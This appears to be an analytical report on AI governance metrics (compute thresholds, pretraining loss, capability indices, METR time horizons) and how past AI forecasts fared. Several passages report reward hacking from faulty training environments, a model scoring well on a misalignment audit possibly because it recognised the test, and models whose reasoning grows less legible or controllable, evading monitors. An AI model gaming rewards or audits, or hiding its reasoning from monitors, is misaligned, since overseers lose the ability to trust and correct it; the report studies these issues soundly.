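With *g* = 3, this takes about 25 months. At the ends of Bengio and colleagues' range, it would take 40 months with *g* = 2 and 15 months with *g* = 6. The rate may also change. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made partly by AI, as early as 2027.

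*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important algorithmic improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A leading company could therefore gain more from the same published discovery than a small group with a few hundred chips.

Reinforcement learning, another source of ability, has grown from a finishing step into a large part of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. Training takes place across about a million practice environments, and big runs occupy more than 10,000 chips for weeks. Developers of the Beam model pretrained it on 6,144 chips for less than four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for another four weeks, using at least 1.7 times as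 much chip time. Much of the reinforcement learning chip time went into generating more than 100 million attempts at tasks for the training procedure to score.

Progress sped up as this method spread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster. The timing doesn't prove that the method caused the speedup, but reasoning models built on the same base model provide more direct evidence, as OpenAI's figures later showed.

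A user can also get better results from a trained model by letting it compute for longer. The model may write out more reasoning, try several solutions and keep the best, or work on a task for days. Generating each token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens therefore uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one of a million tokens uses about 2 × 10^17. The longer answer may be far better, although the training compute is the same.

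Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that rapid growth in inference computation could derail governance through training-compute thresholds. A model below the threshold might match one above it if its user paid for more thinking. But the first very capable systems might also be too expensive to run in large numbers, and stolen weights would be less useful to a thief without a data center. Ord distinguishes this from using the extra computation during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train its successor to produce the same answers quickly, and repeat. That could be a form of recursive self-improvement, and the benefit would remain after the expensive thinking had ended.

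Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were about to enact or revise AI laws that assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to build better models. Companies were already turning to reasoning at the time of use. By late 2026 the concern had proved justified, although pretraining had not stalled, as some people in early 2025 expected it would. Loss at both OpenAI and Anthropic fell quickly in 2026.

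The two measures therefore miss different kinds of progress.

| Source of improvement | Changes total training compute? | Changes pretraining loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A larger pretraining run | Yes | Yes |
| Better pretraining methods | No | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Better reinforcement learning methods | No | No |
| More computation at use | No | No |

Using both numbers together would still leave out the last two rows.

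### Anthropic's loss curve

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, listed first and second on the 2020 scaling paper, helped establish that compute predicts loss. Both are now at Anthropic, and on December 4, 2026, each warned against relying on one of these measures. Kaplan's warning, in a reply to Pachocki, was about loss.

The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, according to 机器之心. It stayed there for the next two versions, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026. By November, an unreleased model, the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, had reached 0.225. Loss fell about twice as fast between April and November as it had on average over the previous three years.

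The table combines these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Losses are comparable only within the same company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them differently.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI* | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| *Anthropic* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
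| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

When models differ greatly in training loss, the ones with lower loss are more capable. Anthropic's 2026 models all have lower losses and much higher scores than its models from 2024 and early 2025. Even among the 2026 models, ranking by loss gives nearly the same order as ranking by score, and the only exception is the pair of Opus 5.5 and the August model. But the gain in score that accompanies a given drop in loss varies widely. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss 0.002 lower, while the August model scored only 1.2 points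 higher than Fable 5.1 with a loss 0.010 lower.

Loss has advantages for anyone who wants to slow development at a chosen point. It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may also provide early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before the riskier phase of reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan notes that loss can also help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit.

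Training loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149. Across Anthropic's three Sonnet models, scores rose 10.5 points with no change in loss.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, the ECI score at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best score among all such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or mixed text. If it also applied to the leading closed models, which have recently gained about 14 points a year, their scores could still rise by about 7 points a year under a permanent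 cap. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer so neatly, because companies facing a cap would probably put more effort into the remaining methods. The cap could therefore slow progress by less than half.

Kaplan also objects that a limit would give companies a reason to let the number get worse. 机器之心 lists several ways this could happen. A developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) near the end of training, add other training goals, switch to a method that doesn't predict one token at a time, or let the format of its training text drift from that of the test. None of these changes would have to weaken the finished model. The developer wouldn't have to intend to cheat, only to stop caring about a number that customers never see. A company would find it harder to lower its ECI score harmlessly, because it would have to sell a worse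 product or lie about its tests, and auditors would be more likely to detect the lie.

Finally, a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward more intensive reinforcement learning on smaller models. They could even move ordinary text prediction into this later phase, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Kaplan thinks this route may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the reward for one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

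Kaplan supports the argument with an automated audit of four models that went through the later phase of training at about the same time. A lower audit score means less misaligned behavior.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better, which fits Anthropic's experience that a stronger base model learns more general lessons from alignment training. But four models are little evidence. A more serious problem, which Kaplan acknowledges, is that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect better recognition of the audit. The comparison also varies model size but not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it supports only half of the claim.

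机器之心 reports that Kaplan concedes that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less of what matters for monitors to read. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less legible, and Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its own reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with the models they watch. They may, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. Pachocki and Kaplan's underlying disagreement is over whether stronger pretraining or heavier reinforcement learning is the greater danger, and the published evidence is too limited to settle it.

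Anthropic's alternative is to keep loss as an early warning and track several other things with it:

- general capability after all training is complete, on an index such as the ECI;
- the ability to evade monitoring, measured with dedicated internal tests;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves humans.

Outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees would test unreleased models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators. Developers would also wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, to allow time for evaluation. This package covers most of the progress that loss misses, but it gives less warning, because an index of finished models is available only after the developer has created the abilities it measures.

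### Reading a break in the trend

OpenAI's figures are a test of how useful the loss trend is for planning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

The two rates give different dates for reaching the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, which begins at a loss of about 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, in early 2027. At the earlier rate, it would take almost a year and a half. A planner who had used the four-year trend would have been badly unprepared for 2026, but the trend since February is based on less than a year of data.

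Part of the recent speed may come from a backlog of improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI may simply have fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power that was already available, in which case the fast rate should fade once the backlog is gone. gw offers this as the default explanation without claiming certainty, and it is a reasonable default. If AI research assistants are instead causing a lasting acceleration, the fast rate should continue, so the next year of loss figures should help to distinguish the two explanations.

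The ECI did not speed up by anything like a factor of seven. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a brief note from December 5 in which METR researchers proposed a reason. They hypothesize that differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning, could explain why loss broke its trend while capability indices did not. If they are right, the missing factor is the computation done when a model is used, which neither training compute nor training loss measures.

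Capability indices can also mislead when people combine several companies into one trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes begun in 2024, observes that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The distinction matters because each company can adopt reinforcement learning for the first time only once, while AI that improves AI research could keep adding speed.

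### Can compute still serve as a filter?

McCandlish wrote on X, also on December 4, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less, and that these included some models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the accompanying argument that much recent progress came from better algorithms, so compute is a poorer guide to the frontier than outsiders assume, and the gap may grow as AI takes over more algorithm research. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors but considered the issue important enough to justify it.

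The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so Anthropic was not staying below the threshold by counting only pretraining. Kaplan goes further than McCandlish. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer with no limits on its research might in future remain at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

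This poses a difficulty for laws that use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models. It also tests the main academic defense of such thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which argued that compute was the best available initial filter for models that deserve scrutiny. Heim and Koessler reasoned that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can count it and know it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

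After McCandlish's disclosure, compute still has three of those four advantages, since people can count it, know it early and verify it. Its correlation with capability is the weak point, because frontier models that fall below the compute threshold escape scrutiny unless another rule applies.

Hooker (2024) had predicted much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Part of Hooker's evidence was that small, recent models had overtaken much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi had released less than a year earlier. At six operations per parameter for each training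 token, Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24, so Llama 3 used about a fifth of the compute.

Hooker recommended replacing a single fixed number with thresholds that change as the field does and a combined index of risk. A moving threshold would help keep a rule from going out of date, but it would not address differences in efficiency between companies, which matter more in light of McCandlish's post. For example, a rule covering the 10% of models with the most training compute would favor a company that reached the same abilities with less compute.

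Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. It had earlier supported 10^26 as a starting point. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would bring many current frontier models back under scrutiny, but a tenfold cut offsets only about 25 months of progress if efficiency triples each year. A legislature that adopted it would have to plan the next reduction at the same time.

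The post also alarmed people who hope to enforce an international agreement by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that if frontier training needs so little compute, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough, and may be already. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov calls this too pessimistic. McCandlish referred to "most" models, so the strongest ones, such as Fable 5, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that later methods have made training three times as efficient, so an equally strong model would still need 10^26 FLOP. Even if he is right, another threefold gain would reduce the compute required to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

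The size of one training run also understates how much compute a company needs to lead. Kaplan and McCandlish both regard compute as essential to AI research, because companies use it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. A company may need an enormous amount of compute to discover the method that lets it do its final training run with little. McCandlish wants rules to be based on a model's actual abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the size of individual runs. A filter based on a developer's total computing power would capture this wider use of compute better than one based on a single model, and the audits proposed by the AI Futures Project would collect much of the necessary information.

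Such a filter would find the companies that make the discoveries, but it would be much less effective against a small group that copies those discoveries later. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years. The group also would not have to pay for the failed experiments that led to the discoveries.

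## How well have forecasts of AI capabilities done?

Researchers have also forecast AI's abilities directly, rather than through compute or loss, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to check the results. Forecasts that extended a recent trend, such as the best score on a benchmark, have done fairly well. Forecasts of when AI would reach a named ability, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, often gave dates that were years too late. Other forecasts predict AI's effects on the world, such as how many jobs it will replace, and many of the best-known predictions about jobs were too early.

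### Contests and surveys

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. He compared the first year's forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting* (2022).

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
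| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. The best model scored 6.9% when the contest opened, and they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva reached that level three years early. Progress was slower than forecast only on the benchmark that used altered images.

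Surveys of AI researchers cover much more distant events. Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest ones, asking researchers for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible. One milestone is machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another is machines that could fully automate every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
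|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when machines will do every task better than people barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. The gap between the columns is another reason not to rely on the medians. A machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job, yet respondents in 2023 put the two milestones 69 years apart. A planner using this survey to pick a year would get a very different answer depending on how the question was worded.

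The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. In 2025 the institute compared the short-range forecasts with what had happened. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

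| Outcome by summer 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score that AI reached on questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. All four outcomes depend on progress in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The same participants expected too much of some climate technologies, so general caution about technology does not explain their underestimates of AI.

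The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025, regularly surveys several hundred experts so researchers can see when opinions change. Bengio and colleagues drew on the institute's forecasts for their 2026 report. In the panel's early results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and AI solved one of them within a year.

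In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, scored a wider set of forecasts against AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were more accurate about trends than dates. Todd expected four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But Todd's numbers for the end of 2026 were too low.

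### METR's time horizon

Benchmark percentages are awkward for long-range forecasts because they stop at 100%. METR proposed a scale without a ceiling in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers find a model's 50% time horizon, measured in skilled-human working time:

1. They pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
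2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. They plot the horizons of successive models against release dates, and fit a line that gives the doubling time.

A simple form of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1. The model should complete half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. A company that needs a reliable worker would therefore care about a much shorter length than the headline number.

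The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison are also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a recent hire two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

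The doubling time has shortened with almost every estimate.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| November 2026, harder tasks | Recent frontier models | 3.6 months |

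The August figure comes from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the January figures come from METR (2026). Some of the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. In the January figures, changing the task set cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth but left the estimate for the whole period since 2019 at about 196 days.

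METR had to change its tasks because too few were still hard enough to test the models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the latest figures, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models on a new, harder set of tasks. They titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

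The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when the first estimate was made. The seven-month trend would have put it at about seven hours 20 months later, in November 2026, which is roughly a quarter of the latest estimate. The rate that ryan_greenblatt measured for 2025 would have given about 23 hours, which is close. Exponential growth did continue, but forecasts based on it depended on which past period's growth rate they used.

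Even experts have trouble judging a forecast before its end date. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March, Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median. The two figures come from different task sets, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the forecast now looks better than Cotra thought in March.

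Independent analysts have found that the doubling time is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest rate, that is more than four months of progress. Such an error would matter little for forecasting the speed of progress, but it could make a law with a threshold of exactly 32 hours take effect more than four months early or late.

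Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI in the range between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's rapid progress up to 30 minutes would be weak evidence of how fast it will progress afterwards.

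### How much warning the trend gives

The doubling time determines how long a planner has between two stages. If *d* is the doubling time, the time to go from a horizon of *h₁* to one of *h₂* is

lead time = d × log₂(h₂/h₁)

Going from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks takes five doublings, because 2⁵ = 32. Five doublings take 35 months at seven months each, or 18 months at 3.6 months each.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
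|---|---|---|
| From 1-hour to 32-hour tasks | 35 months | 18 months |
| From 8-hour to 32-hour tasks | 14 months | 7 months |
| Growth between annual reviews | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Time for the horizon to triple | 11 months | 6 months |

Suppose a company must protect its model weights before a model reaches 32 hours. The work takes a year and starts when a test shows that a model has reached 8 hours. The company would finish two months early at the old rate and almost five months late at the new one. To finish on time at the new rate, it would have to start at about three hours.

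Annual reviews have a similar problem. Between two reviews of a threshold, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow about threefold at the old rate and tenfold at the new one, which could take a model from three-hour tasks to 30-hour tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, made the same comparison and predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet. Reviewing every six months would bring growth between reviews back to about threefold, but would require twice as many reviews.

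A planner who trusted the seven-month trend in March 2025 would have expected 32-hour tasks in February 2028. At the latest rate, the best public model will reach that length around the end of 2026, more than a year early. The planner's error would be measured in months rather than decades, making it much smaller than the errors in the researcher surveys, but it would still be long enough to miss the preparation period for most safeguards.

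### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

The time horizon covers public models, but companies often have stronger unreleased ones. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks, and in November it published an estimate of how fast the company's models are improving. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

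A gain of 10 points would take eight months at the earlier rate and about four at the later one. Under METR's alternative assumptions, the gain could take anywhere from under three months to more than seven at the later rate, and the longest time would mean that the rate had barely changed. The tests behind the index mostly have clear goals and checkable answers, so they don't show whether progress has also sped up in less clearly defined work.

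METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the current acceleration, at a guess about 80%, to AI that helps with research. METR considered other explanations and rejected one of them, faster growth in training compute. The public can't examine the reasons, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

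The faster pace is more likely to last if METR is right about its cause than if it came from the one-time gain that nostalgebraist suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason to prepare for further acceleration, but it is weaker than evidence that it will happen, especially when so much of the underlying material is secret.

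### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its many numerical predictions make it unusually easy to score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July after more data arrived. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

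The group has moved its dates for later milestones both earlier and later. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would prefer, for research, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Forecast | Direction of change |
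|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff falls between late 2027 and mid-2029 | Later than *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Little change | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 | Much earlier |

The April change appears in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) why they wanted to rely less on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, and the forecast date varies greatly depending on the answer. Lifland and his colleagues added forecasts based on revenue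 and on how much AI speeds up programmers, which made them somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, METR's estimate overturned their forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The calculation is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

because METR attributes about 80% of the extra speed to AI. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All of the update's authors now think that one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before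 2028.

They deserve credit for publishing numbers that could turn out wrong and then explaining the revision. But a forecast that moves this far in three months is a poor basis for a fixed schedule of duties. Their simpler methods still give dates about a year apart, from July 2027 to mid-2028. The revision also depends heavily on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by only 1.3 times, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, the same calculation would give an AI effect of 1.24 instead of 1.7, removing much of the reason for the new dates.

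Companies also make dated forecasts when they set targets. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. In September 2026, it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first target was an accurate forecast, but OpenAI controls the work, the definition of an intern and the measurements. A regulator can learn something from such targets about when a company expects to reach a stage, since the company presumably plans its spending around them.

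### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest recent test of whether anyone can predict when AI will gain a particular ability. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed people on when AI could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer gave it an even chance within 27 years, or by around 2050. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

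In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general results, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This is evidence against the view, which some people have argued for, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

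Someone extrapolating the Epoch Capabilities Index would have known roughly how capable the best models of September 2026 would be, but not that they would solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. OpenAI linked its mathematical breakthroughs to a particular level of training loss only after they had happened.

People who looked at mathematics itself had more specific evidence. Scores on MATH passed expectations in 2022, and the Olympiad gold came in 2025, five years before the experts' median date. Those results are reasons to revise a forecast of 2050, but they don't show how far to revise it, because Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in hours. Predicting which problems AI will solve also remains difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems,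 mostly with a single prompt, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%.

A comparable question for a risk threshold might be when AI will be able to design a new pathogen. Progress in biology is far from certain to be as fast as in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof immediately, so models can practice without a laboratory. But a developer that delays writing a test because experts think an ability is 20 years away would be relying on a kind of forecast that has just failed badly in mathematics.

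### From test scores to real work

Forecasts of what AI will do in the world have a different record. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this among four prominent predictions that missed. The other three were that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the site's five settled forecasts, only the Olympiad gold came true. The site selects the loudest public predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, so its score of one in five is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters.

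METR gathered firmer evidence in a 2025 trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers, who worked on software they knew well. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and outside economists and AI researchers predicted savings of almost 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with the tools. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is no guide to AI's present effect on programming. But it shows that people can greatly overestimate the practical value of a model that scores well on tests.

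The gap persists with much stronger models. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its own researchers' use of AI in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A success rate near half on tasks of around three hours would put the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI at about three hours, compared with METR's 27. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this ninefold difference equals almost a year of progress.

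Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the gap is far larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Naam estimates this length at 26.7 hours for the best models in September, by extrapolating from the ECI to METR's scale. The figure for real work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. When both figures are for the same model, the ratio is 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

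The comparison overstates the difference, because METR later measured the best *50%* horizon at only 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, as in the earlier example, it would be about seven hours, and the gap would shrink to roughly 35 times. Real work may also include tasks that no agent could complete, for instance because the agent lacks access to a file. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. Under the same curve, it could do that only on tasks up to a sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon, instead of a quarter. Part of the remaining gap could therefore reflect badly prepared tasks. But a much smaller gap would still matter to anyone who uses test scores to predict when AI can replace researchers.

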